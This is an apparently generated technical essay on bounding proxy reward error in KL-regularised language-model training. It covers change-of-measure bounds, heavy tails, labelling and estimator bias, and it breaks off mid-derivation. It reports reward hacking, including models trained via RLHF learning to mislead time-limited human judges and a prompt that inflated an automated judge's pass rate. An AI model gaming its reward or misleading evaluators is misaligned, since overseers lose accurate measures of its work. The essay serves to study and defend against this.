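# Estimating the moment-generating function of proxy error under a reference policy from finite samples

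## The quantity the guarantee depends on

Proxy error is the amount by which a substitute measure overrates an AI system's output. Developers who train a language model usually cannot judge every output by the standard they care about, so they rely on a score that is easier to obtain, the proxy reward. Training on this score makes overrated outputs more common. Developers often guard against this by keeping the trained model statistically close to the model it started from. A theorem then gives an upper bound on the average proxy error. The bound depends on the distance between the two models and on the moment-generating function of the proxy error, which is an average over the original model's outputs that gives large errors exponentially more weight than small ones. Developers have to estimate this function from a limited number of properly checked outputs, and such a sample is likely to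 miss the errors that dominate the average.

Take a model that summarises scientific articles. The prompt x is an article and the response y is a summary. An expert who spends an hour checking the summary against the article can score it from 0 to 10, and that score is the true reward. A reward model, a second neural network that has learned from people's quick comparisons of summaries, scores it in a fraction of a second. Its output, on the expert's scale, is the proxy reward. The proxy error of one prompt and response is

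e(x, y) = proxy reward − true reward.

A fluent summary that reports an invented result might get 8.5 from the reward model and 3 from the expert, so e = 5.5. A clumsy but accurate one might get 5 and 7, so e = −2. Positive errors are the dangerous ones. Both scores must be on a common scale, because the gap changes with the proxy's units and offset, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out. Only errors that vary across responses do harm, since a proxy with a constant error ranks responses exactly as the true reward does. Wahi reports a production case in which a revised prompt raised an automated judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

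A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each response for each prompt. The reference policy, π0, is the language model before optimisation. The optimised policy, π, is the model that results from training or selection on the proxy reward. The usual measure of the distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the mean over π's own outputs of a log ratio:

KL(π‖π0) = E_π[ log( π(y|x) / π0(y|x) ) ].

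With natural logarithms, the unit of the divergence is the nat. The divergence is zero when the policies agree, and it grows when π often produces what π0 seldom does. If π0 writes a certain kind of summary once in a thousand times and π always writes that kind, the divergence is at least log 1000, or 6.9 nats. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from π0 and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. The divergence of the resulting policy from π0 is at most log n − (n−1)/n, which is 1.8 nats for 16 draws and 3.6 for 100. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves this bound under fairly general conditions. The KL budget, K, is the largest divergence that the developers allow.

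### The change-of-measure bound

The theorem follows from a formula of Donsker and Varadhan, by which the KL divergence equals the largest value, over all functions h of prompt and response, of

E_π[h] − log E_π0[exp(h)].

Any particular h therefore gives a lower bound on the divergence. Put h = λe, with λ a positive number, and write M(λ) = E_π0[exp(λe)] for the moment-generating function and Λ(λ) = log M(λ) for its logarithm, the log-MGF. Then KL(π‖π0) ≥ λ·E_π[e] − Λ(λ). Since the divergence is at most K, rearranging gives the change-of-measure bound:

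E_π[e] ≤ (Λ(λ) + K) / λ, for every λ > 0.

The left side is the mean proxy error of the optimised policy, whose outputs nobody has labelled. Apart from the budget, every term on the right side concerns the reference policy. The bound holds for every policy within the budget, however the developers produced it. If the optimised summariser averages 7.9 on the reward model and the bound is 1.6 points, its mean true reward is at least 6.3, even though no expert has read its summaries.

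A second derivation shows how much the bound gives away. Let π_λ be the tilted distribution, which reweights the reference distribution in proportion to exp(λe), so that π_λ = π0·exp(λe)/M(λ). Writing out the logarithms gives

KL(π‖π0) = λ·E_π[e] − Λ(λ) + KL(π‖π_λ).

The last term is never negative, and dropping it yields the bound. It is zero only when π is the tilted distribution itself.

Because the bound holds for every positive λ, developers can use the value that makes it smallest. As λ grows, K/λ falls, while Λ(λ)/λ rises from the mean error under the reference, when λ is near zero, towards the largest possible error, when λ is very large. Setting the bound's derivative to zero gives λΛ′(λ) − Λ(λ) = K. The left side is the KL divergence of the tilted distribution from the reference, so the best λ is the one at which this divergence equals the budget K. At that λ, the bound equals the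 mean error under the tilted distribution.

Gourgoulias, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2017), in *How biased is your model?*, prove the general version of this result. Among all distributions within the budget, the tilted one has the highest mean, and it attains the bound, so a better derivation can't tighten it. If the errors have a maximum and the budget is large enough to put all the probability on it, the bound is that maximum. For language models, a bound computed from pooled errors is still valid, but it can be loose when some articles are much harder to score than others. This is because tilting over prompts and responses together also shifts weight towards the prompts with the worst errors, and a policy does not choose its prompts.

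### Gaussian errors

The same minimisation appears in operations research as a worst-case expectation over all distributions within a given KL divergence of a nominal one, and the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) notes a closed-form solution for a linear loss and a Gaussian nominal distribution. For proxy error the calculation is short. Let e have mean zero and standard deviation σ under the reference policy, with a Gaussian distribution. Then Λ(λ) = λ²σ²/2, and the bound is

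λσ²/2 + K/λ.

Its derivative, σ²/2 − K/λ², vanishes at λ = √(2K)/σ. Substituting that value gives

E_π[e] ≤ σ√(2K).

With σ = 0.8 points and K = 2 nats, the limit is 1.6 points, as in the example above. If the mean error under π0 is not zero, it adds to the limit.

Because of the square root, quadrupling the budget only doubles the limit. But it also doubles the best λ, and a larger λ puts more of the weight in M(λ) on rare errors. In the Gaussian case, the tilted distribution is also Gaussian, with mean λσ². At the best λ, this mean equals the limit, so half of M(λ) comes from errors larger than the limit. The table shows how rare these errors are when σ = 1.

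| KL budget K (nats) | Best λ | Limit on mean error | Reference outputs with a larger error | Largest n for best-of-n within the budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 in 44 | 19 |
| 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 1 in 740 | 243 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 | about 8,100 |

A developer with a thousand expert labels has seen many of the errors that matter at K = 2, but has probably seen none of those that matter at K = 8 and is relying on the Gaussian formula to describe a region without data.

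How much the formula matters depends on the budget K. For small K, Gourgoulias and colleagues show that the bound is approximately σ√(2K) above the mean for any distribution whose moment-generating function is finite near zero, so the standard deviation is nearly enough to determine how far the bound is from the mean. For larger K, that distance depends mainly on the shape of the tail. Their example is a Laplace distribution, a two-sided exponential, with M(λ) = 1/(1 − λ²) for λ below 1 and infinite for λ ≥ 1. Its standard deviation is √2. At K = 2, the Gaussian formula with that standard deviation gives a limit of 2.8, while the true minimum over λ is about 3.8. At K = 8, the two values are 5.7 and 10.7.

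This is why a guarantee needs an upper bound on Λ(λ). Replacing Λ(λ) in the inequality with any number at least as large, even at a single λ, leaves a valid limit. An overestimate may lead the developers to reject an acceptable policy or stop training earlier than necessary. If the number is too low, the limit looks just as rigorous but may be false. Apart from the slack over prompts, it will be false for some policy within the budget whenever the minimised value falls below the true minimum, because the tilted distribution attains the true minimum. Optimisation on the proxy need not produce that policy, since the proxy reward contains the true reward as well as the error, but the guarantee was supposed to hold whichever policy optimisation produced.

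### When the moment-generating function is infinite

The Laplace example still has a finite M(λ) for small positive λ, and one such λ is enough for a finite limit. When errors are heavy-tailed, M(λ) is infinite for every positive λ, so the change-of-measure bound gives no finite limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines a distribution as heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t, multiplied by exp(λt), goes to infinity with t for every positive λ. This means that large errors become rarer more slowly than any decaying exponential function.

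One might hope that this is a defect of the proof technique and that some other argument would still give a limit. Kwa and colleagues rule that out. In their first theorem they take any heavy-tailed reference distribution with a finite mean and show that, for any target however high and any KL divergence however small, some distribution exceeds the target within that divergence. The construction is simple. Choose a threshold t and raise the total probability of errors above t to c/t, keeping their relative proportions, and scale everything else down slightly. The gain in the mean is roughly c or more, because a share c/t of the outputs now has an error of at least t. Writing p(t) for the original probability of exceeding t, the KL cost is at most about

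(c/t) · log(1/p(t)).

For a heavy tail, log(1/p(t)) grows more slowly than any positive multiple of t, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t increases while the gain stays at c. Since c was arbitrary, this holds for a gain of any size.

Suppose the probability of an error above t under the reference policy is 1/t³ for t of at least 1, and the target is a gain of 5 points. With a threshold of 1,000, the modified policy makes an error above the threshold five times in a thousand, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.07 nats. With a threshold of a million, it does so five times in a million, and the divergence is 0.00014 nats. No plausible KL limit excludes that policy, and someone who read a few thousand of its outputs would most likely find it identical to the reference policy. If the error is standard Gaussian instead, the same gain requires 26 nats at a threshold of 10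 and 250 at a threshold of 100, so the required divergence increases with the threshold.

The second theorem of Kwa and colleagues covers light tails. If the KL divergence is bounded, so is the mean, and the mean approaches the reference mean as the divergence goes to zero. The change-of-measure bound gives the same result: the first part needs a single λ with finite M(λ), and the second needs a λ that shrinks with √K. A third theorem extends the heavy-tailed result to language models. Text generation only appends tokens, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so one can always build a policy that reweights whole responses in the required way. If the true reward is light-tailed and the error is not, there are policies with arbitrarily high proxy reward, almost no KL divergence, and a true reward no better than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart,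 after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They note that the theorem shows only that such policies exist, and that training may well produce a different policy.

In risk theory, *What's in a ball?* (2015) had already described KL divergence as too liberal for heavy-tailed reference models, because even arbitrarily small KL neighbourhoods contain implausible alternatives with infinite expected values.

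Strictly, no language model with a limited output length has heavy-tailed errors. It can produce only finitely many texts, so for each prompt there is a largest error and M(λ) is finite. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and call a distribution "effectively" heavy-tailed if a heavy-tailed curve describes it well and it reaches sufficiently large values. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed. A finite M(λ) is still little reassurance if its size comes from one text in a billion, because the resulting limit is enormous and a sample of practical size is very unlikely to include that text.

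Changing the divergence helps in part. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL budget with a budget in Rényi divergence, which penalises large ratios between π and π0 more severely. They obtain finite limits on the reward for tails that fall like exp(−t^θ), including values of θ below 1, where M(λ) can be infinite. Their limit still depends on θ and a scale constant for the tail, so anyone applying it must supply both, and it doesn't cover power-law tails like the one in the example above. They also find that best-of-n sampling avoids the worst of the problem under the same kind of tail, because it makes no response more than n times as likely as under the reference policy. The construction of Kwa and colleagues, by contrast, multiplies the probability of extreme errors by factors of millions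 or more.

### Assuming the tail

Most of the theory relies on an assumption about the tail. Mroueh assumes that the reward under the reference policy is sub-Gaussian, which means that the log-MGF of the reward minus its mean is at most λ²σ²/2 for every λ, where σ is a constant that can exceed the standard deviation. The same algebra as in the Gaussian case then shows that the optimised policy's mean reward exceeds the reference policy's by at most √(2σ²·KL(π‖π0)). For somewhat heavier "sub-gamma" tails, he adds a term proportional to KL(π‖π0) to this bound.

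These are limits on how much reward a policy can gain, and proxy error is a different variable. The same derivation works with e in place of the reward, but σ must then describe the tail of the error, which a histogram of reward-model scores does not show. Mroueh notes that we may know the tails of the proxy reward but not those of the true reward.

The same habit appears in neighbouring fields. PAC-Bayesian theory bounds the gap between a learning algorithm's performance on training data and on new data. In that field, *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds* (Hellström and Guedj, 2023) assumes that the relevant log-MGF is bounded above by that of a known family of distributions, such as the Gaussian. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) gives guarantees for light-tailed noise and leaves heavy-tailed settings to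 future work.

Because estimating a moment-generating function can take a great deal of data, Gourgoulias and colleagues instead use inequalities that need only a range, a mean or a variance. These inequalities can give loose limits. By Hoeffding's inequality, errors that lie in an interval of length L satisfy the sub-Gaussian condition with σ = L/2, which gives a limit of L√(K/2) above the mean. If the developers of the summariser clip the reward model's scores to the range from 0 to 10, errors lie between −10 and 10, so L = 20. At K = 2 the limit is 20 points above the mean error, even though no error can exceed 10.

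Labelled outputs of the reference policy should do better than that, since they show how large the errors usually are. To replace the assumption, they would have to provide an upper bound on Λ(λ) that holds with high probability, at a λ large enough for the budget. For the summariser at K = 8, even if the errors are Gaussian, half of M(λ) comes from summaries that the reference policy writes about once in 32,000 attempts, and each label takes an expert an hour.

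## Obtaining samples of the error

Each sample of the proxy error comes from one prompt and one response. The developers draw a prompt from a fixed distribution, let the reference policy write a response, record the proxy reward, and have a labeller measure the true reward on the same scale. The error is the proxy reward minus the labeller's measurement. Repeating these steps n times independently gives n independent draws from the distribution over which M(λ) is a mean. If there is a mistake at any step, the errors come from a different distribution.

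The prompts should resemble those that the optimised policy will meet. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, distinguish the prompts used for labelling from those used for evaluation, and the mismatch multiplies their limit on the error. In the change-of-measure bound, the mismatch adds to the KL budget, K. This is because the KL divergence between two joint distributions of prompts and responses is the divergence between the prompt distributions plus the mean divergence between the response distributions. If medical articles make up 1% of the articles sampled and 5% of those in use, the developers must add 0.04 nats to K. If the sampling procedure could not pick medical articles at all, the divergence is infinite and the bound gives no limit on the error.

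The responses should come from the same distribution that the developers measure the KL divergence against. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and sampling settings change the token probabilities. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely tokens, and a cut-off that drops the least likely tokens at each step. These settings were reasonable for comparing reward models, but they would be a bad choice for estimating M(λ) because they remove rare responses.

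The proxy has to be final before labelling starts. If the developers also use the labels to train the reward model, or to convert its output to the expert's scale, the errors on those summaries will look too small. They should use separate summaries for training and conversion.

### Preferences and ratings

Most existing preference data can't supply the labels. Reward models usually learn from comparisons, in which a labeller sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better one. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the labeller prefers y to y′ with probability

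1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)])).

Only the difference between the two rewards appears. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding to r any constant C(x) that depends only on the prompt therefore leaves the fit to the data unchanged. A reward learned from comparisons thus contains an arbitrary offset for each prompt, and so does its error.

A policy can't exploit these offsets, but, like other differences between prompts, they inflate M(λ). Suppose the offsets and the rest of the error are Gaussian, with standard deviations of 1 point and 0.8 points. The combined standard deviation is 1.28 points, and the limit at K = 2 rises from 1.6 points to 2.6.

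It is also hard to infer the size of the gap between two responses from comparisons. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives the example of two improvements that almost every labeller would prefer: correcting a spelling mistake, and replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. The choice frequencies are the same for both. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the better response wins 99.3% of the time when the gap is 5 units and 99.995% of the time when it is 10. Ruling out a gap of 5 at the usual 5% level would take about 450 repeats of one comparison without a reversal. Whitfill and Slocum note that real datasets typically contain one comparison per pair.

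Tang and colleagues' theory needs only the mean square of the error, but they treat even that as not directly observable from pairwise labels. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the optimised policy's mean error is at most the root-mean-square error on the labelled distribution multiplied by a coverage coefficient, which is the root-mean-square ratio between the policy's probabilities and those of the labelled distribution. For best-of-16 sampling, the ratio is at most 16 and the coefficient at most 4, so a root-mean-square error of 0.8 points gives a limit of 3.2 points. The Gaussian KL limit for the same policy is 1.5 points. M(λ) depends on every moment of the error, so it is even harder to obtain from pairwise labels.

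Centring, the common remedy for the offset, takes several forms. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shift each reward model so that its mean over the initial policy's responses is zero. The shift is the same for all prompts, so C(x) remains. Eisenstein and colleagues add a training penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski test subtracting from each score the mean score of other responses to the same prompt. This removes C(x) but also real differences in quality between prompts, which accounted for 26% of the variance of human ratings in their main dataset. When they kept the 30% of responses with the highest scores, centring lowered the mean rating of the kept set for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a 0–4 scale.

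For proxy error, the developers should therefore centre both the proxy reward and the true reward by subtracting from each its mean over the reference policy's responses to that prompt. This cancels C(x), and the bound then limits how much the optimised policy's error exceeds the reference policy's.

Absolute ratings avoid the problem because a reward model trained on them has no free offset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical models with and without each prompt's mean rating as a target. Of the larger models, the one trained with the target selected responses that people rated 0.12 points higher, but it ranked responses to the same prompt slightly less accurately (75.3% against 76.1%). A good score on a benchmark that compares responses to the same prompt is therefore no evidence that the scale is right.

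A one-point difference in rating has to mean the same thing along the whole scale. Whitfill and Slocum object that a response rated 1 out of 5 is not five times worse than one rated 5 out of 5. They asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected more than 25,000 values. Each value measures a difference in true reward, on the same scale for all prompts. The labellers reported that this took 6 to 10% longer than a plain comparison. A model trained on the values predicted held-out values with 56% less squared error than a model trained on the preferences alone.

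### Many prompts, few responses each

Labeling many responses to each prompt can save effort, especially when the expert has to read a long article first. For an ordinary average of bounded quantities, with n prompts and m responses to each, Tang and colleagues give a bound on the sampling error. It has one term that shrinks like 1/√(nm) and another that shrinks like 1/√n, so more responses per prompt reduce only the first term. If every response takes the same effort to label, m = 1 is best.

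The effect is stronger for M(λ) when the bad errors cluster in a few prompts. Suppose one article in 200 has a misleading abstract, and the reward model badly overrates summaries that repeat it. A sample of 1,000 articles with one summary each has a 0.7% chance of missing every such article. A sample of 10 articles with 100 summaries each has the same number of labels but a 95% chance of missing them all. Aouad and colleagues drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Even with 600,000 responses, such a sample has about an 80% chance of missing a kind of prompt that occurs once in 5,000.

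If a new prompt takes more compute than another response, Tang and colleagues recommend about (c₁/c₂)^(2/3) responses per prompt, where c₁ is the compute needed to take on a new prompt and c₂ is the compute needed for each response. The same formula can be applied to an expert's time. If an expert reads an article for 45 minutes and then needs 15 minutes for each summary, the ratio is 3 and the formula gives about two summaries per article. The independent unit is then the article, so two summaries of each of 500 articles yield 500 independent values, each the mean of exp(λe) over one article's summaries. A confidence calculation that assumes 1,000 independent values will be too optimistic.

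### Label noise

Two experts will seldom give a summary the same score. Write the label as the true reward plus noise ξ, and suppose that the noise has mean zero for every prompt and response. The measured error is e − ξ. Jensen's inequality states that the mean of an exponential is at least the exponential of the mean, so for each prompt and response

E[exp(λ(e − ξ))] = exp(λe) · E[exp(−λξ)] ≥ exp(λe).

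Averaging over prompts and responses shows that the noisy errors have a moment-generating function at least as large as M(λ), so this kind of noise loosens the limit but leaves it valid. If the true errors and the noise are Gaussian with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6, the noisy errors have a standard deviation of 1.0, and the limit at K = 2 rises from 1.6 points to 2.0. Averaging two independent labels per summary lowers the limit to 1.8 points.

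Subtracting the noise afterwards is riskier. If the noise were Gaussian with a known, constant standard deviation τ, the developers could subtract λ²τ²/2 from the log-MGF. But *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) found that the noise in people's comparisons of summaries varied strongly from one pair to the next, so no single correction would fit every pair.

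Jensen's inequality also makes the willingness-to-pay labels usable. The difference between the errors of two independent responses from the reference policy to the same prompt equals the centred error of the first response plus an independent term with mean zero, so its moment-generating function is at least that of the centred error. The developers therefore need only the difference between the two true rewards, provided that the proxy is also measured in money. In the Gaussian case, using this difference worsens the limit by a factor of √2.

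Requiring the noise to have mean zero for every response is a strong condition, and a bounded rating scale can violate it. If labellers score summaries from 0 to 10, they can only err upwards on a worthless one. The noise then makes the error look smaller on the summaries where it can be largest.

### Labellers who make the proxy's mistakes

If the reward model and the labeller both score a fluent fabrication as if it were true, the measured error is near zero. The estimate of M(λ) can then be seriously wrong, because the missed errors may be the ones that dominate it.

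Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often this happens. People had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. The researchers compared these verdicts with reliable ones, which came from people without a time limit for the answers and from full sets of tests for the programs. In one of the question-answering set-ups, people accepted 41% of the initial model's wrong answers. After the model was trained on a proxy reward, they accepted 65% of its wrong answers to the same questions. In programming, the proxy was whether a program passed the two simplest tests. People's verdicts correlated more with this proxy (0.59) than with actual correctness (0.49), so using them as labels would have made the proxy look better than it was.

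The effect of these mistakes on the bound depends on how evenly they are spread across kinds of response. If labellers measure the error correctly at least a fraction c of the time for every kind of overrated response, the true M(λ) is at most the measured one divided by c, whatever labels they give otherwise. With c = 0.59, this raises the upper bound on Λ(λ) by 0.53 nats, which is tolerable. But Wen and colleagues' 41% is an average. If labellers always accept even one kind of wrong answer, c is zero and the correction is infinite. The increase after training suggests that labellers miss some kinds of wrong answer more often than others, and that optimisation makes those kinds more common.

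People's weaknesses also depend on the setting. *Search Arena* (2025) reports that, in votes on answers from models with web search, irrelevant citations raised voters' preference for an answer almost as much as supporting ones did (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). But *SciArena* (2025) reports that voters on a platform for questions about scientific literature clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. An expert who spends an hour on an answer should catch much that a quick vote misses.

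The developers should also hide the proxy's score from the labellers. In an experiment with 410 annotators, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that those who saw a language model's suggested labels shifted their own strongly towards them. Evaluating the model against these labels raised its F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, by as much as 0.56 on some labels.

### Missing labels

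Some outputs never receive a label. The expert may be unable to trace a claim, or two labellers may disagree and the developers discard the item. Let u be the fraction of outputs without a label. Then

M(λ) = (1 − u) · E[exp(λe) | labelled] + u · E[exp(λe) | unlabelled].

The data provide no information about the second mean. If no error can exceed B, the second part is at most u·exp(λB), and this bound can't be improved without further assumptions. For the summariser, B = 10 because the scores are clipped. The table assumes the labelled errors are Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 0.8, sets K = 2, and uses the best λ in each row.

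| Outputs without a label | Limit on mean error (points) |
| --- | --- |
| none | 1.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.0 |
| 1 in 100 | 5.9 |
| 1 in 20 | 8.2 |
| 13.5% or more | 10 |

In the last row, log(1/u) is no larger than K, so a policy that writes only unlabellable summaries is within the budget, and the limit equals the cap. This much missing data is plausible. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, discarded about 30% of its factuality items because two language models disagreed about which answer was most accurate. That may be sensible for a benchmark, but a sample of errors with the same fraction missing would give no useful limit at this budget.

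The proxy reward is known even for unlabelled outputs, so developers can use it to bound the error more tightly. If the true reward can't be below 0, the error can't exceed the proxy reward, and developers can enter 0 as the missing label. An unlabelled summary with a proxy reward of 4 then counts as an error of 4 instead of 10. This bound helps least with the fluent, highly scored summaries that matter most.

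Reweighting promises more. Suppose the expert labels each output with a known probability q(x, y). Giving each labelled output the weight 1/q makes the labelled outputs stand in for the missing ones, and the weighted average of exp(λe) has the right mean. If the expert labels all short articles and a random half of the long ones, each long article counts twice. (Developers can also choose q deliberately, to label more of the outputs where they expect large errors.)

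The method fails if q is zero for some kind of output, because no weight can represent outputs that never appear in the labelled sample. Tang and colleagues' reweighting also requires the labelled distribution to cover everything the policy produces, and the ratio of probabilities to have a finite mean square. If q is small but positive, the estimate is correct on average, but one labelled output with a very large weight can dominate it. The worst case is when q depends on the error itself. For example, if experts give up on a summary because its invented result is hard to trace, the missing summaries have larger errors than labelled ones with the same length and topic, so weights based on length and topic do not correct the bias.

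### Stand-ins for the true reward

Because experts are slow, much of the research replaces them with a stronger model. Gao and colleagues (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard, generated 100,000 comparisons with it, and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on them. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model. Labels are then nearly free, so this set-up works well for testing an estimator against a known answer. However, it measures only the proxy's score minus the gold model's. Gao wrote in a forum post that this leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want, which plausibly contains most of the difficulty.

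The true error is the sum of two parts, proxy minus gold and gold minus truth. If Λ₁ and Λ₂ are their log-MGFs, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Λ(λ) ≤ ½Λ₁(2λ) + ½Λ₂(2λ).

Unlimited gold labels make it possible to estimate the first term to any desired accuracy. Estimating the second term still requires experts, and it must be estimated at twice the λ, where rare errors have even more weight. Omitting the second term means assuming that the gold model is right wherever the proxy is badly wrong.

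A good deal of evidence contradicts that assumption. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that the errors of ten language models acting as judges had a mean pairwise correlation of 0.21, making the ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate judges, even those from different companies. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language-model judges also repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of automatic judge. A judge that shares a mistake with the model it evaluates marks the wrong answer as right, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges systematically overstate the accuracy of weaker models for this reason. Both that paper and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* recommend calibrating judges on trusted labels. However, *Nine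 Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) cites a proof that a judge no more capable than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of trusted labels required.

Some automatic judges are fairly accurate. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked a judge's stated probabilities against an answer key on all 25,600 responses that a policy wrote during each training run. The probabilities were off by about 7 percentage points on average, and the mean reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. This is encouraging for tasks with answer keys, but both figures are averages, and M(λ) can be large even when the average error is negative.

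An ensemble of reward models trained with different random seeds measures how much the models disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce the exploitation of proxy errors but do not eliminate it, because all members reward some of the same faults, such as overlong summaries. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that when the members share a bias, a growing ensemble converges to the policy that is best for the biased mean reward. Gleave and Irving compared an ensemble's disagreement with its actual error on artificial labels whose true probabilities they knew, and found a rank correlation of at most 0.36.

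More elaborate uncertainty estimates don't solve this problem. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several methods on preference probabilities, which do not contain C(x). It finds no consistent winner, and larger models tend to be more overconfident. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains a reward model that outputs an interval for each response, with a guarantee on how often the intervals contain the reward. Even if exactly 95% of the intervals contain the reward, the other 5% miss it by an unknown amount.

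A distributional reward model goes further and outputs a whole probability distribution p for the reward of each response. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive from it a pessimistic reward for use in training,

r̃(x, y) = −β · log E_p[exp(−r/β)],

where β is the weight of the KL penalty. Ensemble rules such as taking the mean or the minimum are limiting cases. The formula contains a log-MGF, but of a different variable. Its expectation runs over the model's beliefs about one response, while M(λ) is a mean over responses of the actual error. If the model is certain that the summary with the invented result deserves its 8.5, the belief has no spread and r̃ is also 8.5, but the error is still 5.5.

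The two quantities would coincide under perfect calibration, meaning that among responses with the same p, the true rewards are distributed as p. With β = 1/λ, the mean of exp(λ(proxy − r̃)) over the reference policy's responses would then equal M(λ), and no labels would be needed. Hahami and colleagues name calibration as a precondition for their method. Ensembles usually have only a handful of members, which makes the estimated spread uncertain. With five members, the relative error of the estimated variance is about 71%. For M(λ), calibration would also have to hold far out in the lower tail of p, where the model assigns a small probability to a highly rated summary being worthless. Checking whether worthless summaries turn up among the highly rated ones as often as predicted takes expert labels, and many of them if the predicted frequency is one in 10,000.

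## The plug-in estimate and the range in which it can be trusted

Once the developers have n independent labelled errors e₁, …, e_n from the reference policy, the obvious way to estimate Λ(λ) is to replace the mean over the reference policy with the mean over the sample:

Λ̂(λ) = log M̂(λ), where M̂(λ) = (1/n) Σ exp(λe_i).

This is the plug-in estimate. Substituting it for Λ(λ) in the change-of-measure bound and minimising over λ gives the plug-in bound. Both take a few lines of code and always return a finite number.

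Suppose the expert has labelled four summaries and the errors are −1, 0, 1 and 3. At λ = 1 the exponentials are 0.4, 1, 2.7 and 20.1. Their mean is 6.0, and the estimate is the logarithm of that mean, 1.8. At λ = 3 the largest exponential is 8,103 and the other three add up to 21, so the estimate of 7.6 depends almost entirely on the summary with error 3.

### Bias and variance

M̂(λ) is an ordinary sample average, so its mean over repeated samples is exactly M(λ). Taking the logarithm introduces a bias. The logarithm is concave, and Jensen's inequality then gives

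E[Λ̂(λ)] ≤ log E[M̂(λ)] = Λ(λ),

with equality only if every output has the same error. Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024), in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*, make this argument for Λ(λ)/λ, which in finance goes by the name of entropic risk. Minimising over λ lowers the result further, because the mean of a minimum is never more than the minimum of the means. The plug-in bound is therefore too low on average, which is the unsafe direction.

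The variance of a single term exp(λe) is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean:

Var[exp(λe)] = M(2λ) − M(λ)².

The precision of the estimate at λ depends on the moment-generating function at 2λ, where rare errors have far more weight. For Gaussian errors, the variance of a single term in the average, divided by M(λ)², is exp(λ²σ²) − 1. With σ = 1 and 10,000 labels, the standard error of M̂(λ) is 1.3% of M(λ) at λ = 1, 7% at λ = 2 and 90% at λ = 3. At λ = 4 it is 30 times M(λ).

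The plug-in estimate can't fall below zero, so a standard deviation of 30 times its mean implies a very skewed distribution. Nearly every sample gives an estimate below M(λ), and the few samples that contain an extreme error give estimates far above it. The estimates average to M(λ) only because of those few, so a developer with one sample will almost always get an estimate that is too low.

Sadana and colleagues simulated this with insurance losses from a Gamma distribution with a mean of 2.4, using samples of 50 to 500 losses and 10,000 repetitions. The underestimate grew with λ and was still substantial with 500 losses. The formula above explains why. At λ = 2, the largest value they used, the variance of the exponential is about 200 million times the square of its mean. (They also correct the bias, which requires fitting a distribution to the tail.) Bounded variables have a milder form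 of the same problem. For variables between 0 and 1, *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) finds that the bias and variance of the plug-in estimate of entropic risk both become very large as λ grows.

### Linearisation and the critical λ

In the example with four summaries, the estimate at λ = 3 was close to 3 × 3 − log 4 = 7.61. The same happens in any sample. The sum of the exponentials is at least its largest term and at most n times that term, so

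λ·e_max − log n ≤ Λ̂(λ) ≤ λ·e_max,

where e_max is the largest error in the sample. As λ grows, the largest term takes over the sum and the estimate approaches the lower end, a straight line with slope e_max. Physicists call this linearisation. The true Λ(λ) for Gaussian errors is a parabola, so beyond some λ the estimate falls behind it and never catches up.

Rohwer, Angeletti and Touchette (2018), in *Convergence of large deviation estimators*, work out where this begins by comparing two locations on the error axis. One is the region that M(λ) comes from. If the errors have density p, then M(λ) is the integral of exp(λx)·p(x), and for large λ nearly all of it comes from a narrow region around the peak of that product, at the point x* where

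λp(x*) + p′(x*) = 0.

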